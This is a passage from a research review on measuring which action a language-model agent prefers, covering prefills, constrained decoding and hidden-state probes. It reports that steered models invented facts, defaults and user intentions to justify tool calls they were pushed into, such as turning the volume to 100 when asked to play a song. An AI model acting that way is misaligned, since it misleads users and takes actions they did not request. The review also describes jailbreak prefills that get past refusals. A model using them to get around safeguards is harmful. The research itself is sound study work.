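If the model would begin its reply with something else, the experimenter can begin the reply for it. A prefill is text placed immediately after the marker that opens the model's turn, which the model continues as though it had written the text itself. For the date question, the prefill could be `{"action": "`. The next token then has to start an action's name, and comparing the probabilities of the three names gives a forced answer. Okcu and colleagues' maze experiment used forced answers to track the model's preferred move, and other methods use a probe to choose the prefill.

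Cappelletti and colleagues used the prefill "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". On MMLU, it raised the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B's most probable next token was a valid label from 9.5% to 99.3%. When only the labels were compared, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Gemma-2-9B gained most, an average of 25.9 points over 14 tests, and the prefill fixed the failure on SciQ described above.

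The prefill also reduces a subtler error in first-token scoring. An initial "A" may stand for option A, or it may begin a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C". The second case is much less likely after "my answer is:".

Prefilling doesn't always work. Even with a prefill, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, put a valid label first on only 41.2% of MMLU questions. Gemma-7B's accuracy on a test of moral choices fell from 77.5% to 64.3%, although Cappelletti and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across all models and datasets. They chose the wording of the prefill because it did well in preliminary trials, so an untested prefill might do worse.

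On three of the tests, prefilled scores were often about as accurate as freely written answers that another model had sorted into options. But this doesn't show that the prefill recovers the choice the model would have written, because two methods can both be right 80% of the time and still disagree on up to 40% of questions if their errors fall on different ones.

A prefill also changes the context, so it measures π(a | x, prefill) rather than π(a | x), which can matter a great deal. Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique from attacks on safety training, in which someone starts the reply with "Sure! Here's the answer:" so that the model continues with something it would normally refuse to write. If a prefill can turn a refusal into an answer, it can presumably also turn "it depends" into a choice. When a model hedges in free writing but picks "search" after a prefill, the forced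 answer shows which action it favours once it has to name one, but isn't evidence that it had already chosen.

### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding enforces the format for the whole reply. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. At each step, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply, sets the probability of all others to zero, rescales the rest and draws the next token from them. Every finished reply then parses, but the replies are not a sample of what the model would produce if it only followed the format.

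Suppose the model starts its answer with action A 60% of the time and action B 40% of the time. Answers that start with A end up in a valid format only 10% of the time, perhaps because A needs complicated arguments, while those that start with B do so 90% of the time.

Under blocking, both first tokens are allowed, so the first draw still gives A 60% of the time. The program then forces the rest of the reply into a valid form. The final result is A in 60% of replies and B in 40%.

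Conditioning on validity means letting the model write freely and keeping only the replies that parse. Valid replies that choose A make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 of all replies, and valid replies that choose B make up 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. B's share of the valid replies is therefore 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86%.

The two methods favour opposite actions because blocking rescales at every step. If Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, then a valid reply y has probability

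- under blocking: p(y | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)
- under conditioning: p(y | x) / P(valid | x)

Conditioning divides the probability of every valid reply by the same number, here 0.42, so their relative probabilities don't change. Blocking divides each reply's probability by a number that depends on its path. Replies with A are usually invalid, so blocking multiplies the probability of the valid ones by 10, compared with only 1.1 for valid replies with B. This makes A more likely relative to B than it is under conditioning.

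Whether 60% or 14% better reflects the model's preference for A depends on why its replies fail. If A stands for calling a tool, and the model usually calls it with a missing bracket, then the first token expressed the choice and blocking recovers it. Conditioning would discard most of the tool calls, which is the same bias that comes from dropping malformed answers. But if most replies starting with "A" continue with "possible answer could be C", blocking would cut that sentence off and record A, which the model was not going to choose. Finding out why the replies fail requires reading a sample of what the model writes without constraints.

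Two lists of allowed tokens can look the same to a person but produce different results. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5, with randomness switched off. The model gave one rating when the allowed tokens were plain digits and another when they were digits with a space in front.

In larger tests, the same model's ratings correlated with human ratings at −0.16 when it had to answer in whole numbers and at 0.42 when it had to use decimals between 0 and 1. The prompt also told the model which format to use, so the difference can't be attributed to the blocking alone. A preference measured with one set of allowed tokens needs checking with another set before anyone treats it as a property of the model.

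Nguyen and colleagues reduce the interference by letting the model reason freely and blocking tokens only after a trigger, such as an opening brace or the token that ends the reply. In their example, Llama 3 8B first works out in ordinary prose that Bob's final dance partner is Helga. The constraint then takes effect, and the model adds a JSON object naming option A, Helga.

For the agent that wrote a paragraph about leap years, this would mean waiting until the model was about to stop and then making it name an action. The forced part is short and comes after the model's own reasoning, so it interferes with the choice less than blocking from the start. When tracking swapped objects, Llama 3 8B scored 39% with this method, compared with 27% when a separate model extracted the answer from the text. When joining the last letters of words, the two methods were about equal. Nguyen and colleagues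 acknowledge that models sometimes fail to match their own conclusion to the right option, so the forced choice can still differ from the conclusion in the text.

### Scores taken before the model reasons

Many agents reason before they act, so a score taken at the start of the reply can miss how the reasoning changes the choice of action. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide a direct comparison in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict what would happen next in ALFWorld, a household game played in text. One version learned from the true outcomes, another learned from outcomes from other situations, and a third received random rewards. All three became much better at the game. When the prompt listed the available actions, the untrained model succeeded in 11.5% of attempts and the trained versions in 30.4% to 37.3%.

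Che and colleagues then compared the models at 710 fixed decision points in two ways. For the direct score, they prefilled the tag that opens an action, added up the log-probabilities of each available action's text and rescaled them. For the written choice, they let the model reason and answer 64 times and counted the final actions. They measured how similar two models' choices were by their overlap:

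overlap(p, q) = Σ min{p(a), q(a)}

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no actions. When actions were scored directly, all the models had similar preferences. After reasoning, the trained models resembled one another more closely and had all moved away from the untrained model. Training had changed the models' behaviour a lot, but the direct scores showed little change in which actions they favoured.

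But part of that shift could be a change in formatting. Che and colleagues put all replies without a readable action into a single "failure" category and included it in the overlap. Two models that split their readable choices identically would therefore have an overlap of only 0.5 if one gave unreadable replies half the time and the other never did. Training reduced failed actions in the game from 63.3% of steps to between 14.3% and 19.5% for these three versions, although these figures also include readable actions that the game couldn't carry out. Recomputing the overlap on readable actions alone would show how much of the shift was a change of choice.

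The direct scores use total log-probability with no correction for length, so a shared bias toward short actions may make the models look more alike than they are. The result also comes from one 7-billion-parameter model in one game.

Even so, the experiment is a good reason to keep the two measurements separate. The direct score estimates what the model would do if it had to act immediately. An agent that normally reasons first can prefer a different action after reasoning, and the malformed answer comes after that reasoning.

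### When two readouts can't disagree

A direct score and a written answer are sometimes guaranteed to agree, in which case their agreement is not confirmation. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, set out to test whether language models can lose the ability to recognise a correct form but still produce it, or the reverse, as some people with brain injuries can lose reading but not writing. The paper defined "comprehension" as giving the correct form a higher probability than one competitor, and "production" as writing the correct form under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

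If greedy decoding writes a one-token form, that token scored higher than every other token in the vocabulary, including the competitor, so a model can't succeed at production and fail at comprehension on such forms. Likewise, if an agent's greedy choice at some position is "search", then "search" also outranks "answer" there, and comparing their scores adds no evidence. First-token scores and written answers could disagree in the 2024 experiments only because the models wrote their choices later in the reply, after other text.

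The opposite mismatch, where a model ranks the right form first but doesn't write it, can easily occur because ranking compares the form with one competitor rather than the whole vocabulary. In the example with 3.5% of the probability, A outranks B although the model will almost certainly write something else. So when an answer is malformed, this kind of mismatch alone isn't evidence of a preference the model failed to express.

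Saldaña Ulloa next disabled parts of the models to see whether damage to comprehension went along with damage to production. The two were correlated in three models, at 0.22 to 0.48, but this was largely an artefact of the scoring. The comprehension score was the average log-probability of the correct form minus that of the competitor, and the production score was the same log-probability minus that of the most probable token. Anything that makes the correct form less probable therefore lowers both scores, even if it has no separate effect on either ability.

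Changes in a alone explained 96% of the variance in production damage and 57% in comprehension damage. Comparing b with c removes the shared term, and the correlation was then only 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claims that depended on this comparison.

The models were small and the task was very different from choosing an agent's actions, but the problem is arithmetic and would affect a larger model in the same way. Suppose someone measures an agent's preference by the log-probability of "calculate" minus that of "search", and its ability to state the preference by the log-probability of "calculate" minus that of the top token. The two measurements will tend to rise and fall together because both contain the log-probability of "calculate". To support the claim that a preference exists separately from the written answer, the second measurement must be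 able to differ from the first. Counts of actions in freely written replies and measurements of hidden states from before the reply begins both meet this requirement.

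## Can hidden states predict the action before any answer is written?

A model computes the hidden states for its prompt before it writes anything, so later formatting errors can't affect them. If a probe can recover the preferred action from these states, it might do so even when the reply is malformed.

Researchers have built such probes mostly to predict whether a model will call a tool or answer directly, using open models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some predict the model's action very well, but the study most relevant to malformed answers measured something else.

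### How to build a probe

The researcher runs the model on several hundred or several thousand prompts and saves the hidden state **h** at a chosen layer and token position. A common position is the last token of the prompt, because each position can draw only on the tokens up to that point and the last one has the whole prompt available. Each prompt also gets a label y, for example 1 if the model went on to call a tool and 0 if it did not. The probe is usually a logistic regression:

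P(y = 1 | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here **w** contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b is a constant. Training adjusts **w** and b to make the labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then measures how well the probe predicts the labels of prompts it was not trained on.

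Testing on held-out prompts is essential because a probe can have far more weights than training examples. Sun and colleagues joined the hidden states from all layers, which gave 135,168 numbers per prompt for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 663,552 for the 70-billion one, and trained on 900 prompts. A logistic regression with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of 900 prompts, even a random one. Reporting the best of many layers also inflates the result, unless the researcher chooses the layer without looking at the test data.

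The label determines what the probe measures. For the question about days between two dates, the same hidden state could be labeled by whether the model calls a tool, whether it would get the answer wrong without one, or whether a human expert thinks it should call one. Only a probe trained on the first label measures the next-action preference, and a high AUROC on either of the others doesn't show that a probe can predict the action. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for need and for action on the same hidden states. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The action probe scored at least 0.4 across a broad range of layers and positions in nearly every model, and did best in late layers.

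How well a probe on the prompt can predict the action is also limited, because the same prompt always produces the same hidden state but can lead to different actions in different runs. Suppose a model calls a tool in 80% of runs on half of the prompts and in 20% of runs on the other half. A probe that perfectly identified which half each prompt belonged to would still have an AUROC of only 0.80. An AUROC near 1 is possible only if the prompt almost completely determines the action.

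A probe may predict the action correctly even if the model has not yet chosen it. A request to multiply two numbers in the trillions may lead to a calculator call whether the model selects the calculator immediately or after a page of reasoning. A probe that detects large numbers would predict the call in both cases.

### Predicting tool calls before the reasoning starts

The most direct test of early choice is *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open models that write out their reasoning before they act. Some tasks came from When2Call, a benchmark in which the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or explain that the available tools can't help. The others came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and included both requests that an available tool could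 handle and requests that it could not.

Esakkiraja and colleagues labelled each case with what the model did, "tool" or "no tool", rather than with the correct action, which both benchmarks specify. They trained separate probes for a sample of layers and for nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the point where the reasoning ends and the action begins.

Before the first reasoning token, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.90 for every combination of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of the four. The AUROC dropped sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. Later tokens can still draw on the hidden states of the prompt, so the drop doesn't show that the model lost the information.

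The early probe's prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, and that later prediction almost always matched the action. For comparison, two unrelated predictors that each predicted a tool call 57% of the time, about the share of When2Call cases where a call is correct, would agree in 51% of cases. So the early prediction is informative, but the reasoning could still change the outcome in up to a fifth of cases. Early agreement was lower in a third model, gpt-oss-20b.

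To find out whether the signal influences the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. They subtracted the average hidden state before "no tool" replies from the average before "tool" replies:

**v** = mean(**h** | tool) − mean(**h** | no tool)

They then replaced **h** with **h** + α**v**, using a positive α to encourage tool calls and a negative α to discourage them. For each direction they tested 100 new cases in which the model had originally done the opposite. With the strongest steering, the action changed in the following share of cases:

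| Actions changed (%) | Towards a tool call | Away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53 | 26 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21 | 11 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79 | 58 |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%, although the weakest settings changed as few as 2% of actions. When Esakkiraja and colleagues added a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, no actions changed, so the tool vector probably did not work merely by disturbing the model. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) also isolates a tool-call vector, which transfers across tools and types of request.

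The steered models often wrote plausible reasons for the new action. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model originally declined, but with steering it wrote that setting the volume was the right response and set it to 100. Two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's switches to a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. The reasons given in a malformed answer may therefore not be what led the model to the action they support.

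The experiment doesn't show that the hidden state before the reasoning had already fixed the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from that state but added it throughout the prompt and the reply, so it could have influenced the choice during the reasoning. Changing only the state before the reasoning would be a better test. Their main results also lack a text-only baseline, a classifier given the prompt but no hidden states, so part of the high AUROC could come from obvious mismatches between the request and the tools.

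Even if we know that a model will call a tool, we may not know which one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states predict the choice in a small experiment with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 15 requests, the experiment removed the tool that the request needed and recorded which other tool each model named, which gave 35 replacements. Comparing the hidden state at the last prompt token with a vector for each of the 14 remaining tools identified 16 of the replacements, whereas guessing would identify two or three. The hidden state from before the removal identified only 8. The state therefore depends on the available tools as well as the request, as expected if it reflects a preference among the available actions.

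### The Llama models that almost never made a valid call

Sun and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model's choice can still be read out when its answer is malformed. Their two Llama models almost never produced a valid call when told to reason first, yet probes on the same models had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94. Sun and colleagues concluded that the models had information about whether they needed a tool but couldn't express it in their replies.

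The When2Tool benchmark varies how much a tool would help. Some tasks test calculation, from 20 + 20 to arithmetic on numbers in the trillions. Others test knowledge, from the capital of France to facts about invented organisations. A third group tests the ability to follow a procedure, from a one-line program to a long series of loops. The probe used the hidden states at the last input token to predict whether the model would fail the task without tools.

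This probe detects whether a model needs a tool, but in the same experiments the models' actions didn't follow need closely. With the default prompt, the larger Llama model made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of the benchmark's easy tasks unaided. A perfect readout of need would have predicted that the model would answer most of these tasks directly.

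Researchers could not have trained an ordinary action probe on the larger model's failed runs. When told to reason first, the model made no valid calls, so every run would have had the label "no tool". Researchers could instead have a grader record whether each reply announced a tool call, then test whether the earlier hidden states predicted that announcement. This would test for a preference that the model did not express in the required format, although the labels would still depend on the written text.

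Sun and colleagues also don't specify which of their ten prompts the model was given when they collected the hidden states. The prompts used five instructions about tool use, each with and without a request to reason first. If the model was given the default prompt, the probe results and the failed replies come from different contexts, and a preference in one may not exist in the other. If it was given a reason-first prompt, the hidden states still come from before the reasoning, which could have changed the preference.

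The probe may also have relied on how difficult the tasks looked. For the smaller Llama model, the probe's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.89 within each difficulty level, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But tasks at the same level can differ in visible ways, such as whether they mention an invented name.

Sun and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B by training a second probe to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. They then used each probe to decide when the model should call a tool. At about 0.46 calls per task, the model's accuracy was 84.8% with the need probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. The difficulty probe had fewer training examples and saw no medium tasks, which could explain some of the small gap. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the need probe detects visible signs of difficulty.

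Even if difficulty did not affect its predictions, a probe for whether a tool is needed would not show that the Llama models had chosen to call one in the runs where no valid call appeared.

### Starting the reply from the probe's prediction

Sun and colleagues also used the probe to control the model, with a method they call Probe&Prefill. The probe estimates the probability p that the model needs a tool. If p is below a threshold, the software starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then writes the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, this reduced tool calls by 38% on average across six models and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

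The average conceals large differences between the two Llama models. The smaller one often ignored the opening sentence, so Sun and colleagues also tried a forced version. It begins a tool call with the opening of the JSON object, up to the field for the tool's name, or begins a direct answer with `\boxed{`. A threshold of 0.1 sends most tasks to the tool opening, and a threshold of 0.5 sends fewer. Over 2,250 tasks, the results were:

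| Accuracy / tool calls | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, no prefill | 79.5% / 3,708 | 83.1% / 4,377 |
| Opening sentence, threshold 0.1 | 69.2% / 3,027 | 88.4% / 2,976 |
| Forced format, threshold 0.1 | 79.9% / 3,561 | 79.0% / 3,609 |
| Opening sentence, threshold 0.5 | 69.7% / 2,381 | 88.3% / 2,871 |
| Forced format, threshold 0.5 | 69.6% / 2,105 | 56.0% / 1,830 |

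At the low threshold, forcing the format by starting a JSON object raised the smaller model's accuracy by more than 10 points over starting with a sentence about needing a tool. After the sentence, the model could still continue in prose or answer anyway, while after half a JSON object it could do little except name a tool. The model could evidently complete a useful call once the software had begun it, so at least part of its difficulty was in starting the call.

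This advantage disappeared at a threshold of 0.5, and the larger model did worse with the forced format at every threshold. This is probably because starting with `\boxed{` makes the model give its final answer before it can work it out. At a threshold of 0.9, where most tasks received that opening, the larger model's accuracy was only 33.9%. Forcing the format restored control over the number of tool calls but didn't reliably improve the answers.

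On tasks that required a chain of three tool calls, the opening sentence instead increased the Llama models' tool calls, which had been too few under the default prompt. Accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2% for the smaller model and from 62.4% to 80.3% for the larger, at the best threshold for each. All these comparisons use the default prompt as the baseline, so they don't show directly whether a prefill would have helped in the runs where the models had to reason first.

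These results don't measure the model's preference, because the probe and the threshold decide how the reply begins. A further experiment on Qwen3-4B comes closer to measuring it. Sun and colleagues kept the opening sentences but replaced the probe with other signals. One was the probability that the model's first token would open a tool call. Another, which they call self-ask, was the probability that the model would answer "No" when asked whether it could solve the task without tools. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% with self-ask and 85.6% with the first-token probability.

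Of these signals, the first-token probability most directly measures whether the model is about to call a tool, but it was the worst guide to when a call would help. This would be expected if the model's preference for calling a tool differs from its need for one, since a model that calls tools too often will give a high probability to calls it doesn't need. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the probe was trained on 900 labelled examples and the other signals weren't trained this way.

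### A choice that forms during the reasoning

In some tasks, hidden states contain little information about the action until the reasoning is nearly over. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B part of a conversation between several people and had it decide whether to speak or stay silent. Staying silent was the right choice at about 87% of the decision points in the full dataset. The model could either reason first or reply immediately with a single token.

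Mendi and Bent labelled the hidden states with the model's final decision and compared the probe with a text-only baseline that used the words in the conversation. They also kept apart examples from different types of source material, because a probe trained on the mixture could learn to recognise where a conversation came from. The results for the model with reasoning were:

| Position | AUROC |
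|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | 0.631 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% through the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

The early probe outperformed predictions from the text by less than the variation between test splits. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the decision was about as hard to predict as from the conversation alone. By contrast, a probe on the same prompt in Esakkiraja and colleagues' tool experiments would have predicted the decision well from the beginning.

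Before the reasoning, the hidden states did contain information about why an intervention might be useful, for example because someone had made a factual mistake or needed a definition. A probe for this averaged 50.6% accuracy across five categories, compared with 20% for guessing and about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to 33.5%. The model apparently represented the kind of situation before it represented what to do, much as a tool-using model can represent a need for a tool before it has chosen an action.

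The probe scored 0.976 at the end, after the model had written its reasoning. That reasoning might already have stated the decision, and the text-only baseline did not include the reasoning, so the probe may have recovered a conclusion that a person could have read.

Changing the reasoning gives better evidence that it contributed to the choice. Mendi and Bent found that 27.7% of decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and 40.3% changed when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning therefore preserved about 13 percentage points more decisions than filler did, so the content had a modest effect beyond the presence of a reasoning passage.

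In a version of the model that answered directly, by contrast, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only baseline. But Mendi and Bent had fine-tuned this version to output the decision immediately. When the original model wasn't allowed to reason, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. The difference between 0.664 and 0.997 therefore combines the effects of removing the reasoning and training the model to decide without it.

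The late choice may also depend on the researchers' use of short, reconstructed excerpts of conversations. With complete conversations, the hidden states before the reasoning contained a modest signal about the decision beyond the text, although the decision was still much easier to predict after the reasoning. A probe trained on the excerpts performed near chance on the complete conversations.

### When is the choice there from the start?

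Refusals look more like the tool choices in *Therefore I am. I Think*. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open reasoning models harmful and harmless requests. A probe on the hidden state of the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse or comply, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95 when they analysed each kind of request separately.

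They then tested how much the rest of the reasoning mattered. They kept the first part of a reasoning passage, sampled eight final responses, and calculated the share q that refused. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), which is 0 if all responses have the same outcome and 1 if they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2. A 95% to 5% split on every passage would give 0.19.

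This shows directly that the outcome was usually stable early in the reasoning, which a probe alone can't show. Reasoning still matters in some cases, since switching it on changed the most common outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of request. The text control also covered only the first generated token, so it doesn't measure how much of the probe's success a classifier could match from the wording of the request.

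Other answers are predictable in advance too. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, asked models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to explain their reasoning briefly and then answer a multiple-choice question about common sense or social situations. Probes on the prompt predicted the eventual answer better than a random baseline. Similar probes predicted which animal would appear in a story and how long a response would be. Some models could also estimate their own response length when asked, but much less accurately than the probes.

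As in the tool experiments, the predictions became worse in the middle of the response and recovered towards the end. But Dong and colleagues reused probes trained at other positions, so part of the drop may come from the probes fitting the new positions poorly. They leave open whether the information they found affects what the model writes.

On problems that need several steps, the model may not have an answer before it starts reasoning. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe on the prompt recovered the final answer to depth-2 reasoning problems 17.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.0%. According to the paper, a probe used during the reasoning may also detect the candidate that the model is about to mention instead of the one it will finally choose. For example, if an agent writes "I could search for this, but calculating is safer", a probe just before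 the word "search" could detect "search" even though the model will choose "calculate".

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests the effect of reasoning without using a probe, by stopping the model after successive steps and requesting an answer immediately. Accuracy was 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the complete reasoning. Stopping early should have made little difference if the model had its final answer from the start and could state it on request.

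Across these findings, the action tends to be predictable early when it depends on something the model can recognise from the prompt, such as a harmful request or a missing tool, and later when it depends on intermediate results that the reasoning must first produce. Okcu and colleagues' maze experiment fits the second case, since the model typically had not settled on a move early in its reasoning. However, this pattern comes from comparing different models and tasks, and no experiment here varied only the number of necessary steps.

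When an answer is malformed, what an early probe could recover depends on when the agent chooses its action. Suppose the agent working on the date question normally chooses "calculate" as soon as it has the prompt. If its reply then turns into prose, the hidden state from before the reply may still indicate that preference. But if the agent would have chosen "calculate" only after noticing the leap year, and a length limit cuts it off before then, there is no final choice for the early probe to find.

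### Probes that check a finished tool call

Once a call is complete, a different kind of probe can estimate whether it contains a mistake. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 BFCL tasks each. They used the hidden state at the last token of each generated call and labelled the call correct or incorrect. The errors included wrong values, missing arguments, invented tools and output that the checker couldn't parse.

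Probes on most of the models had AUROCs above 0.80 across most layers, and they worked better on the 70-billion-parameter models than on those with about 8 billion. Many probes also detected kinds of error absent from their training data. However, they would raise many false alarms if used as a warning system. A probe that caught 90% of the errors would also flag 50% to 60% of the correct calls in the smaller models and about 34% in the larger ones.

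These probes run after the model has chosen and written the call, so they estimate the call's quality rather than which action the model preferred. They might help an agent decide whether to execute a call or retry it. But Yeats and colleagues excluded models that got 20% or more of the tasks wrong, which removed the three with the most unparseable output (Gemma-3-1B at 52.1%, Granite-20B-Code at 31.7% and Phi-4-mini at 10.1%). The remaining models produced unparseable output on at most 7.1% of tasks, so the results are weak evidence about models whose answers are often malformed.

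## Is a probe reading the model's choice or the prompt?

The tool-choice probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues accurately predicted a model's action before the model wrote anything. But such a probe may be detecting only features of the prompt that tend to lead to a calculator call, such as very large numbers, whether or not the model has already chosen to make that call.

Hidden states contain enough of the prompt that a probe could be reading the prompt instead of the model's choice. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reconstruct a prompt from another model's hidden states. The reconstructions were accurate when they used the states of every token at one layer. The paper also tested methods that answer questions about hidden states in ordinary language. With Llama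 3.1 8B, the better of two methods answered 64% of factual questions correctly, the same score the model got when it received only the text.

Researchers use several controls to test whether the model has already turned the prompt into a choice. Each control rules out a different way a probe could succeed even if the model had not yet chosen.

### Random labels

A probe might simply memorise which inputs go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. The difference between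 the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the neural network could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

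The control labels have to follow something the probe could exploit. For an agent, a researcher could assign a random action to each task template and use it as the label for every prompt built from that template. A probe that does well on this control can recognise templates, so it may also have learned the usual action for each one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed, which happens more often with states from early positions, so the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded this control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

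*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports results that fail the check. The paper studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. Nadaf gave six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters short tasks, such as naming an object's colour, and trained neural-network probes to predict the answers. A prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the probe's top ten guesses. Nadaf tested each probe on inputs not used in its training and compared it with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. A probe passed if its accuracy was at least 0.05 higher than the control's.

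On the colour task, the real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models, but the controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover nearly all of them, whatever the object is, so Nadaf rejected all six results. By contrast, a probe for the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B passed, scoring 0.912 against 0.346 for its control.

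An agent's action set is usually even smaller than a list of colours, and one action often dominates. In the Why2Speak data, silence was correct about 87% of the time, so a probe for the correct decision could be about 87% accurate by always predicting silence. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, which is a good reason to report AUROC as well.

Selectivity has limits as a measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that would count as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. A more serious limit for agents is that a highly selective probe may still be reading the prompt. For example, a probe that predicts a calculator call by detecting large numbers would do much better on real labels than on random ones, because large numbers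 and calculator calls really are related.

### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a more direct test. If it predicts the action as well as the probe does, the probe's success is no evidence that the model has chosen. The result depends heavily on how good the text classifier is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same layers four times.

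Kirin used a probe to predict whether a model's eventual answer to a logic puzzle would be correct, based on the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin included only runs in which a detector found no stated answer by that point.

| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 generated tokens | 0.515 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
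| Text, read by a word-frequency classifier | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and of the required proof | 0.686 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 |

The probe on the hidden states outperforms the word-frequency classifier but does not outperform DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification. A comparison with the word-frequency classifier alone would suggest that the hidden states contain information the text lacks. However, DeBERTa's result depends on how the runs are labelled. When Kirin labelled each run by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe reached 0.777. A text-only baseline therefore shows how much one particular classifier could extract, which may be much less than the text contains.

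Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising hard questions. In a second set of puzzles, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The signal therefore did not come from the question, but it was visible in the first words of the reasoning, where the word-frequency classifier reached 75%.

An equivalent test for agents would compare two runs of the same prompt that ended in different actions. It can work only after the model has started writing, because the hidden states at the end of the prompt are identical in both runs.

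If the text classifier and the probe do equally well, the model may still have made an early choice. For example, if an agent selects the calculator as soon as it has processed a large number, the number in the text and the agent's choice would predict the call equally well. Comparing the classifier with the probe then couldn't show which one the probe is reading.

### Another model's hidden states

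A probe can also outperform a text classifier simply because hidden states conveniently summarise the prompt, already organised by topic and difficulty. Another language model's hidden states summarise it similarly but contain nothing about the first model's choice. If Qwen's hidden states predict Llama's tool calls as well as Llama's own do, the probe is probably using features of the request.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own hidden states at the end of the question or another model's. On the full test sets, the model's own states had no consistent advantage.

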